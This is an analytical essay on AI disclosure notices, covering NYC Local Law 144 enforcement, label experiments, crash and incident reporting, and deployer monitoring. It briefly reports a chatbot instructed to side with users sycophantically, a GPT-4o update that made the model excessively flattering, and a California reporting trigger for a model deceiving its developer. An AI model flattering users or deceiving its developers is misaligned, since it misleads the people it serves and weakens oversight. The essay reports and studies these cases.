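Wright and colleagues warn against concluding that 95% of employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The employer decides whether this describes its own hiring, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls that discretion "unfettered".

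Suppose two banks use the same program to score applicants. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview 35%, so the law applies. The second reverses those weights, so the law doesn't apply. If neither posts a notice, only the first has broken the law, but an applicant can't tell which bank that is because she sees the same online form at both.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why the students found no documents from an employer. The employer may not use a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit it prefers not to publish. It may notify applicants privately, or may have posted the documents where the students didn't look. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

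The compliance rate depends on how many employers use a tool that the law covers, which is unknown. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. If 10% of the 267 used a covered tool, about half of those had complied. If 50% did, only about one in ten had. When the researchers asked employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to avoid having to comply, but still used them elsewhere.

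There is some evidence that employers hide bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit that showed two ratios below 0.8. The published results may therefore make hiring software look fairer than it is. Gerchick and colleagues add that many audits lack data on some applicants' sex or ethnicity, and that including those applicants could often push a ratio below 0.8.

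### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department received two complaints in that period, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). This agrees with *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), in which the department's head told the city council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. Mayuga also said that it had neither expertise in AI nor new money for the task.

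Part of the problem was 311, the city's general helpline. The auditors made 12 test calls to it, and only three reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. But lost calls can't be the main reason so few complaints were recorded. If three in four real complaints were also lost, the two recorded complaints would imply only about eight attempts in a city of more than eight million people.

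A better explanation is that hardly anyone was in a position to complain. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites people to report an employer that used a tool without meeting the requirements. Applicants who received no notice have the strongest grounds for complaint, but they are the least likely to complain because they don't know that the employer used a tool. If an employer did notify applicants, it obeyed at least that part of the law.

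This also undermines the department's reply to the audit that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. We would expect about two complaints whether nearly every employer obeyed the law or nearly every employer ignored it, so the number isn't evidence for either.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies without waiting for complaints and found at least 17 possible violations, involving, for example, the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, and whether the results were public. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review can show what was happening at the much larger number that had published nothing.

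Observers disagree about whether the department could investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave it no power to do so, but Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report the Comptroller's view that it had the power and rarely used it. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to examine bias audits more carefully and to route complaints properly, although most affected people had no reason to use the complaints system. It declined to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations in other ways.

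That may change under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who took over in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes lawsuits and settlements from his first months over delivery workers' pay, hidden fees and employment agencies. None of the actions it describes concerned Local Law 144.

### What deployers object to

Cost is the most common objection, and in Europe it helped cause the delay. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, writes that the Commission presented the package containing the AI Act changes as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. That figure also covers changes to the rules on cookies, data sharing and data protection, so it gives little indication of what telling people about AI costs. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the AI Act still requires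 too much of high-risk systems and that the delay has only provided more time.

Notices are probably among the easiest duties to meet, because a deployer can add a sentence to a form or letter it already sends. Knowing which forms and letters need the sentence is harder. Washington Legal Foundation advises employers to make an inventory that includes AI features inside ordinary office software, which takes staff time. But without one, an employer would also struggle to trace a wrongful rejection to the program that caused it.

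While New York City was drafting its rules, employers also complained that waiting ten days after giving notice would slow recruitment, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. An employer can largely avoid this delay by putting the notice in the job advertisement, which usually appears well before anyone reads the applications. Candidates then see the notice before deciding whether to apply.

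Trade secrets are a more serious objection when the law requires an explanation. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) list companies' reluctance to reveal confidential information among the main limits on explaining AI decisions, along with the inability of anyone to fully explain some models. Fisher Phillips noted that vendors might refuse to tell employers which data their models use, which would leave employers unable to pass that information on.

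None of this justifies hiding that a tool exists, since a notice with the program's trade name reveals no more than the vendor's own advertising. For explanations, the EU's Court of Justice offered a compromise in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the company that scored her had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, but did not have to hand over the algorithm. If it considered some of this information a trade secret, it had to show the material to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

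Deployers' best argument is about how broadly the laws define the technology they cover. Connecticut's law covers any technology that processes personal data and whose computed output is a substantial factor in an employment decision. Read literally, that definition could include a spreadsheet that adds up interview marks. If every employer has to send a notice about its spreadsheets, applicants will have trouble picking out the notices that matter.

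New York City narrowed its definition. Gerchick and colleagues cite research which found that industry lobbying had shaped it, and the narrower definition let employers decide for themselves that they were exempt. Wright and colleagues propose defining a tool by its purpose. The law would cover any system that turns data about job seekers into a score or ranking, regardless of its technique or how the employer uses it. Both banks in the example would then have to give notice, as would an employer with a simple points formula like Svea Ekonomi's.

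Employers would still have a reason to keep quiet under a broader definition. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and the city had barely enforced the law. An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost more, so its lawyers may reasonably advise it to risk the fine. Wright and colleagues suggest a public collection of audits in a standard format, and note that the present system doesn't legally protect employers that publish. Such protection would make employers more willing to disclose bad results, but it could also make it harder for people the tool wrongly rejected to get compensation.

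## Does telling people help them notice and report failures?

Even if every employer in New York City had sent the notices the law requires, a rejected applicant would still have had to see the notice, understand it, remember it when she was rejected and find somewhere to complain. Researchers have run many experiments on notices and labels, mostly with news articles and social media posts. Most measure trust, which is weak evidence about detection because people can trust a decision less without finding what is wrong with it. A few measure whether people catch errors, and almost none count complaints.

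### Missing a notice at the top of the page

In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people reading news articles. They put a notice about AI at the top of each article and asked participants to read it first. Even so, six of the 40 (15%) said afterwards that they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. People who open a refusal letter at home get no such instruction, so presumably more of them would miss a notice.

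*Signals of Provenance* (2025) found that blind and low-vision people often missed single-line labels on AI-generated media, partly because their screen readers gave no meaningful context for the labels.

Longer notices did not take more effort for the people who read them. In the eye-tracking study, a one-line notice made readers look longer and move their eyes more, while a notice of several sentences did not. Prajod and colleagues suggest that one line makes readers wonder what the AI did without telling them. This is tentative because each group had only 17 people and the articles without a notice always came first. In interviews, readers also preferred either the detailed notice or a short one that they could expand.

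### Do labels help people find errors?

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and the rest had human-made ones. Half of each kind made a false claim. One group saw no labels, and another saw a correct label on every AI image. For another group, the researchers deliberately made a third of the labelling wrong.

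| Post | Effect of having labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | People caught more of the false claims |
| True claim, AI image | People believed fewer of the true claims |
| False claim, human-made image | People caught fewer of the false claims |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

The benefit in the first row was small. People recognised 84.9% of these claims as false when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't, so the label prevented about one in six mistakes. Across all the posts, people who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have relied on the label instead of examining the claim more closely. Similarly, viewers in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) followed the labels on pictures of faces even when the labels were wrong.

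In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested error detection more directly. They gave 505 Americans a short introduction to logical fallacies and asked them to rate how logical 32 comments on news stories were, using a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. Different groups judged the same kinds of comments but saw different labels.

| Label on the comments | Average rating of the flawed comments |
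|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Comments without a fallacy averaged 3.84, whatever the label. The AI label didn't help people spot the flaws, since those who saw no label did just as well. But people became much less critical when they believed a human had been in charge. Humans had written all the comments with AI assistance, so the accurate label was one of the two that made people least critical.

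Many deployers could truthfully write in a notice that their staff make decisions with the help of AI. If the result for news comments also holds for decisions, that wording could make people less likely to look for a mistake than if they had read no notice.

The group with no label also complicates the earlier finding that customers who are told nothing assume a human made the decision. If these participants had assumed a human author, they should have been as lenient as the people who saw the "human" label, but they were not. Perhaps people now suspect AI in online comments by default, or perhaps the lesson on fallacies had already made these participants careful.

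Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in a situation closer to a real harm in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything they measured. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered moral trust in the chatbot, by 0.18 standard deviations, but people remained about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to apologise.

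The plain banner probably taught participants nothing, since they presumably already knew they were using a chatbot. Its failure is poor evidence about embedded AI, where a notice would give people new information. The result for the specific warning is more worrying, because people understood it well enough to trust the chatbot less but still didn't apply it to the advice they had just received. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap from an experiment with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*.

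### What people conclude from a missing label

Labels also affect how people see unlabeled content. Pennycook and colleagues found an "implied truth effect" in which putting fact-checking warnings on some stories makes people trust the others more, as if somebody had checked them.

AI labels seem to have a weaker version of this effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed people in Germany Instagram-style posts and found that seeing labelled images made unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic. This change was about a fifth the size of the labels' effect on the labelled images. It would explain why people in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images once other posts had labels. An earlier study of headlines by Altay and Gilardi found no effect on unlabelled items, so it may be limited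 to images.

People who trust unlabelled posts are relying on platforms to label thoroughly, but platforms miss many deepfakes. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, collected posts on politically and socially sensitive topics from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts that experts identified as deepfakes. At that rate, if 10% of posts on some topic are deepfakes and platforms never label a real post by mistake, a missing label lowers the chance that a post is a deepfake only from 10% to about 7%.

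Nobody seems to have tested the implied truth effect with decisions about people, but it could easily arise there. A job applicant who has received AI notices from two employers might conclude that a third, which sent none, reads every application by hand. That conclusion would be unreliable in New York City, where researchers found few notices.

### Remembering the notice months later

An applicant or customer often sees a notice long before anything goes wrong. An insurance customer, for example, may have accepted the terms of service a year before her claim. Even in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, some participants could not correctly identify the label at the end, after spending almost half an hour rating comments that all carried it.

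Repeating a notice could help people remember it, but it could also cause notice fatigue, where people stop paying attention to a message because they see it so often. The evidence on AI notices is thin. A newsletter article, *a label does not change behavior*, describes a 2026 study that followed people over time and found that AI labels on social media had short-lived effects, but it doesn't identify the study, so I wouldn't put much weight on it. But there is a simpler reason to expect fatigue. If an insurer uses AI somewhere in every claim and puts the same sentence in every letter, the sentence doesn't help a customer tell a suspicious refusal from an ordinary one.

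If the notice is in the refusal letter, the customer reads about the AI and the refusal together, so she doesn't have to remember an earlier notice. This doesn't help when she hasn't been refused anything.

### From suspicion to complaint

People who suspect a mistake still need a way to report it that they can find and trust. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes Myers West's survey of social media users whose posts had been removed by the platforms. Of those who answered, 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some of those who hadn't appealed didn't know how, and some expected no reply. All the respondents knew their posts had been removed, and people who answer such a survey probably care more about the issue than most.

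Few experiments have measured reporting. The detailed notice in Prajod and colleagues' eye-tracking study included an email address for reporting errors, but the study measured eye movements and effort, not whether people would use the address. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reported illegal posts on an imitation social network with different kinds of AI help. The experiment measured how accurately they chose the legal provision that a post had broken, not whether a notice prompts people to report.

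The closest evidence on notices is the RAND experiment, in which Treyger and colleagues found little sign that knowing about an algorithm would discourage people from taking legal action. The best evidence on making it easier to complain is the 28% rise in complaints after the FTC simplified its website. An insurer could test the effect of notices directly and cheaply by adding one to a random half of its refusal letters and counting the complaints and successful appeals from each half.

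### Why a deployer would rather say nothing

Insurers have little reason to run that experiment, or to send the notice at all, because disclosing AI use can reduce sales. In a well-known field experiment that Luo and colleagues published in 2019, a Chinese financial company offered loans by telephone to more than 6,200 customers. The chatbot sold as well as skilled staff when customers didn't know they were talking to one, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it identified itself at the start of the call. Voice chatbots were a novelty then, so the loss would probably be smaller today.

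The penalty still exists. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, the result was consistent across 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss of trust. However, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news writing, found that only some kinds of disclosure reduce trust.

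Schilke and Reimann also found that people who stay silent lose even more trust if someone exposes them later. A deployer deciding whether to send a notice therefore has to weigh a certain loss of trust from disclosure against a larger but uncertain loss from exposure. Silence loses less trust on average when the loss from exposure, multiplied by the chance of exposure, is smaller than the loss from disclosure. If exposure loses twice as much trust as disclosure, this is true whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%, and for most embedded AI the chance is probably far below that.

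Competition may not push companies to disclose their use of AI, because people tend to take silence as a good sign (the implied truth effect). If customers were suspicious of silence instead, companies with good systems would disclose to stand out, and soon only the worst would stay silent. A company whose program wrongly refuses many claims also has more to lose from a notice than one whose program works well, since the notice could lead to successful complaints as well as a loss of trust. Voluntary notices are therefore likely to come from the companies whose customers need them least. A legal duty to disclose removes the advantage of silence only if someone enforces it.

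### False alarms, and what drug regulators know about them

A notice can also lead people to blame AI for something it didn't do. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that 48.9% of the group that saw only correct labels believed some human-made images had been wrongly marked as AI, though the question may have suggested the idea. People are generally poor at telling whether AI made something. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicious reviews on Amazon, cites experiments in which 4,600 people told AI-written self-descriptions from human ones 50 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. People who write with AI every day do much better, so a reviewer who accuses an author of using AI could be perceptive or mistaken.

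For decades, drug regulators have dealt with notoriety bias, in which publicity prompts more reports of a side effect. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants, warns that such an increase doesn't necessarily mean the side effect has become more common.

In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of bad reactions that reached the national monitoring centre:

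| Period | Reports per month |
|---|---|
| Before any coverage | 6 |
| During newspaper coverage | 26 |
| During television coverage | 79 |

The authorities insisted that the medicines were pharmaceutically identical. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television news had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. Reports of three side effects that the news had not mentioned, including dizziness and irritability, each rose by only about four to seven a month. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to.

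They may be right, but the numbers alone don't prove it. The review of drug reactions described earlier found that typically 94% go unreported. If that held here, the six reports a month before the coverage came from about 100 reactions a month, and 79 reports could come from the same number of reactions if more people reported them. Publicity can uncover real harm and create false alarms at the same time, and the count alone can't distinguish them.

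Another drug case shows how problems can be missed when people aren't told about a change. In February 2011, the composition of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed in Israel. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* describes how patients began to report hormonal problems to doctors and other health staff, who didn't know about the change and so didn't connect the problems to it. Only some of the cases reached the health ministry, which later told the manufacturer to alert doctors and patients. Much the same would probably happen if a lender or hospital changed its AI system without telling anyone.

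Eltroxin had undergone a similar change in New Zealand in 2007. According to *The Nocebo Effect*, reports there rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months, although the active ingredient was the same. The review treats the surge as psychological. I'm less sure that all of it was, because the problems in Israel came to light before health staff had heard of any change, though patients there may have noticed that their tablets were different.

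False alarms matter even if nobody acts on them, because someone has to read them. When France changed its own version of the drug, Levothyrox, in 2017, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects, 42% of all those collected that year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. At the monitoring centre in Nice, 1,372 of the 1,544 patient reports that researchers reviewed were about Levothyrox, so a serious problem with any other medicine would have been easier to overlook.

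A regulator could expect something similar, on a smaller scale, after a law on AI notices takes effect. Using MacKrill and colleagues' method, it could compare complaints about matters the notices mention with complaints about those they don't, such as late payments. It could also check how many complaints succeed. If complaints double but the number that succeed stays the same, the notices have mostly produced false alarms, whereas if both double, people are catching mistakes they used to miss.

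### Three notices for one refused claim

Consider again the driver whose insurer refuses to pay for her damaged car. Suppose that a program compared her photos with her description of the accident and rated them as inconsistent, and that a claims handler accepted the rating. The insurer could tell her about the program in three ways:

- **In the terms of service.** A line that she accepted when she bought the policy mentions that the insurer may use automated tools.
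- **With the decision.** The refusal letter includes the sentence "We used AI to help assess your claim."
- **With the decision, the system's name and a form.** The letter names the program and its version, describes the rating, and links to the ombudsman's complaint form with these details already filled in.

The following figures are invented, apart from the 28%, which comes from the FTC's website. The insurer refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. 2% of customers remember the line in the terms, while 60% read the notice in the letter. Without the link, 5% complain to the ombudsman, whichever notice they get. The link raises the number of complaints by 28%. Three-quarters of the people who complain under the third design use the link, and every complainant who knows about the AI mentions it.

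| | Terms of service | With the decision | With name and form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused customers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Know about the AI when refused | 20 | 600 | 600 |
| Complain | 50 | 50 | 64 |
| Complaints that mention AI | 1 | 30 | 58 |
| Complaints that name the program | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Complaints from the 9,000 rightly refused | 450 | 450 | 576 |

Moving the notice from the terms to the letter raises the number of complaints that mention AI from one to 30, but no more people complain. The third design adds only 14 complaints from wrongly refused customers, but 48 complaints name the program. If the insurer also uses one program to detect fraud and another to estimate repair costs, the ombudsman can tell which of the three programs is causing problems.

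The third design also depends much less on customers reading the letter. If only 20% of them noticed the sentence in it, the second design would produce ten complaints that mention AI, and the third would still produce 51, because the form supplies the program's name even when the customer missed the sentence.

Under all three designs, nine in ten complaints come from people whose claims the insurer was right to refuse. The link adds 126 of these complaints, and the real share could be higher if an easy form attracts weaker complaints. Unless the ombudsman has staff to deal with them, the extra complaints could slow detection.

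The wording of the letter matters too. Readers in Nahar and colleagues' study were lenient towards "human with AI assistance" but not towards "AI with human assistance". A letter that begins with the program's rating and then mentions the handler who accepted it may therefore keep the driver more alert than one that begins with "our claims team". The letter should also make clear how much the handler did, because the driver can't complain that nobody reviewed her claim unless she knows it. Schwarcz (2026) argues in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* that an insurer injures a customer when it refuses a claim without meaningful human review or an adequate explanation, and that the law has focused instead on whether the customer was owed the money.

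Even the third notice doesn't give her what she needs to show that the rating was wrong. Stewart argues that sharing the evidence behind a decision would also benefit deployers by revealing defects they would otherwise miss. If the insurer sent the driver the photos with the supposed inconsistency marked, she might see that the program had mistaken a shadow for an old dent. The insurer could then look for the same mistake in its other refusals.

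## What can find failures without relying on the people affected?

A refusal letter that names the insurer's program helps reveal a failure only if the driver reads it and complains. A failure can also show up in the insurer's own records, in the prices a tester sees or in what an employee tells a regulator. The table compares six methods that don't need a complaint from the person harmed. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

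| Method | Who must know that AI is involved | Harms it finds best | Speed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | The company that has to report | Sudden, visible events such as crashes | Days, once the company knows | The company, by not looking |
| Monitoring by the deployer | The deployer, to trace the cause | Gaps between groups and changes after an update | Weeks | The deployer or its supplier |
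| Independent audits | The deployer and the auditor | Faults of the kind the auditor tests for | Months | The deployer, by limiting access |
| Test accounts | Nobody | Differences in prices and other instant results | Weeks | The company, by closing the accounts |
| Researchers' access to data | The researchers, to trace the cause | Bias in past decisions | Years | Whoever holds the data |
| Whistleblowers | One employee | Faults the company has found and kept quiet | Unpredictable | The employer, through threats or secrecy agreements |

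### Crashes that car makers must report

American road safety shows how mandatory reporting can work. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes involving two kinds of technology, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, are meant to do all the driving, at least under some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout.

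The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The deadline depends on the technology and the damage:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag going off, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
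| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage | The 15th of the next month, with exceptions for some minor damage | No report |

The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, such as the car's own data, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. The company has to report the crash even if it hasn't checked the facts. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

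Suppose a car hits a cyclist while driver assistance is on. The cyclist sees a person at the wheel and has no reason to suspect software. If the car sends its maker a record of the crash, the maker knows that the system was on and must report the crash, even if the cyclist blames only the driver. The 30-second window also ensures that a crash is counted when the system hands back control just before impact. Without the window, such a crash could look like an ordinary driver's mistake, the kind of misplaced blame that Elish described.

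The order also covers suppliers such as Bosch, Mobileye and Nvidia, which sell components or software to car makers. Each company must report a crash involving its product or make sure that another company has. A crash is therefore less likely to go unreported because a car maker doesn't know what is inside a component.

But not every car sends data to its maker. NHTSA's web page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that makers of Level 2 systems may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. If the owner doesn't mention that the system was on, and the car kept no record, the crash may never be reported. For these cars, reporting under the order still depends on what a person knows and says, though that person is usually the driver, not the cyclist.

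### What the crash counts can show

The first published data covered 367 crashes involving driver assistance over nine months, including 273 with Tesla's systems, according to WHDH's *NHTSA releases Tesla Autopilot data as scrutiny mounts*. Tesla's 74% share could mean its systems were worse, more people used them, or its cars sent back better data. NHTSA cautions that a maker with good data transmission may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call.

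*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes involving automated driving systems from July 2021 to June 2025. Those involving light vehicles rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, with another 434 in the first half of 2025. In 97% of the rear-end crashes, the other vehicle ran into the automated one, so a crash report doesn't show that AI caused the crash. It does show that AI was driving around the time of the crash, which is more than most complaint records show.

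The rise in crashes also doesn't show that the technology is getting more dangerous, because companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drive. For example, CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) draws on the published reports, but that total could be high or low depending on how far the vehicles drove. NHTSA declined to add mileage to the reporting requirements when it reviewed the order. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early warning system and explains that investigators can ask for mileage later.

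NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to withhold the system's version, the crash description, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Outsiders would need the version to link a cluster of crashes to a faulty update. NHTSA still sees all three, so the secrecy limits journalists and researchers more than it limits the agency.

Companies can also report late. Claims Journal (2025) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry after Tesla filed reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In an October 2025 letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, NHTSA asked about faults in the parts that cars use to send data. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and had been in the news. NHTSA checks police reports,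 news stories and customers' complaints for crashes that companies have missed, so it still relies partly on the public to check companies' reporting.

The order has become less demanding since 2021, when companies had 24 hours to report serious crashes. The 2023 amendment gave them five days for less serious ones (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The 2025 amendment dropped the one-day deadline and excluded some minor damage, so counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, with 106 companies on the list, despite earlier speculation, reported in Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, that the new administration would repeal it. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation and expects about 3,700 new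 reports a year on driver assistance, similar to the current number, and about 5,400 on automated driving, which would be a steep rise.

### Reporting duties for other kinds of AI

No comparable order covers lenders, insurers or employers. The main laws on reporting AI incidents in Europe and the United States require a report only after much graver or rarer events, as described by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*:

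| Law | Events that trigger a report | Position in December 2026 | Must anyone publish the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | Unclear, because most rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 | No |
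| California, SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a frontier model, or loss of control over one, causes injury or death; a catastrophic risk causes harm; or a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | In force | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same events as in California | Starts in 2027 | No |

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. An earlier version of New York's law would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. In California, developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Europe's reporting deadlines are two days for incidents involving infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for everything else.

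Neither American law would require a report of a refused loan, a stopped benefit or an inflated insurance premium. Article 73 comes closer, because credit scoring and CV sorting are high-risk uses. But if a model refuses a good borrower because of a wrong address, the lender does not have to report it unless the refusal also breaks a law that protects fundamental rights, such as a ban on discrimination. Svea Ekonomi would have had to recognise its own formula as discriminatory before reporting it. Article 73 does not cover the driver who pays €80 too much, because the high-risk list includes life and health insurance but not car insurance.

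Even the reports that companies do file may not reveal a pattern. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine the reports that different European authorities receive. If a CV-sorting program wrongly rejected people in ten countries, each authority could receive just one report and treat it as an isolated case.

The crash order also has triggers that leave little to interpretation, such as an air bag going off, whereas a lender can dispute whether a refusal was unfair. The closest equivalent in lending or insurance might be a refusal that the company later reverses, since that leaves a dated record that the company changed its decision. As with Medicare Advantage, though, a company can reverse a refusal because it has received missing documents, and refusals that nobody challenges would never trigger a report.

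### A refusal rate that doubles without anyone noticing

A deployer has the results of all its decisions, so it doesn't have to wait for a single dramatic event to find a failure. In an invented example, an insurer receives 10,000 claims a month, 500 of them on forms that it translates into English. A supplier then updates the program that checks the claims.

| Claims | Number per month | Refused before the update | Refused after the update |
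|---|---|---|---|
| Written in English | 9,500 | 570 (6%) | 570 (6%) |
| Translated | 500 | 30 (6%) | 60 (12%) |
| All | 10,000 | 600 (6%) | 630 (6.3%) |

The total rose by 30 refusals, which wouldn't look unusual on its own because chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 34 between two months. Among translated claims, chance would typically produce a difference of only seven or eight, so a rise of 30 stands out. Refusals of English claims didn't change, so a general cause such as stricter company policy is also unlikely.

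The 30 extra customers get the same letter as the 30 whom the insurer would have refused anyway. None of them can tell that the refusal rate for people like them has doubled, even if the letter mentions AI. An analyst can see the increase without knowing that the program uses AI, but must know when the program was updated to suspect that the update caused the rise. The insurer would then have to read some of the refused claims to check whether the translated ones were weaker that month.

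This method has limits. An analyst who compares 100 groups will find a few large differences by chance. They can't compare groups by ethnicity if the company never recorded it. If a program has treated everyone equally badly since its first day, there is no better-treated group or better month to compare with.

Checking a random sample can find that last kind of failure. Suppose independent doctors reviewed 500 randomly chosen Medicare Advantage denials that nobody had appealed, and judged 100 of them wrong. If their judgments were right, the share of wrong denials among all unappealed denials would very probably be between 16% and 24%. Researchers could then estimate how many of the millions of unappealed denials are wrong without relying on guesses.

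Lenders have a harder problem because they learn which approved borrowers fail to repay, but not whether the people they refused would have repaid. Their records therefore don't show which applicants they wrongly refused. A lender could check by approving a small random share of the people its model would refuse, but some of those borrowers would default.

Finding that something changed is also easier than finding out why. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recount in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial. They want companies to keep logs of what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) did, along with records of its design and the tools it used. In their example, a customer service agent sometimes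 can't access a customer's order history and offers generic advice instead. The customer would probably just think the service was poor, but the log would show the failed request.

### Why deployers miss things or don't look

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines what the participants said with a review of 87 papers. It is mainly about generative AI, so some of the obstacles it describes may be smaller for older technology such as credit scoring.

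Participants complained that there are no trusted standards for what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. Without such standards, the insurer in the example could choose to track only its overall refusal rate, find that it had moved from 6% to 6.3%, and truthfully say that it monitors its AI.

Developers also often don't know how customers use their models, and customers can't inspect how the products they buy work. An insurer may not know that its claims software contains AI, especially if the supplier added it in a routine update, so it has no reason to compare results from before and after the change. One workshop participant mentioned staff who use AI on personal devices, which poses the same problem as the benefits caseworker who secretly used a chatbot. Monitoring such use would mean watching what employees type, which raises privacy concerns.

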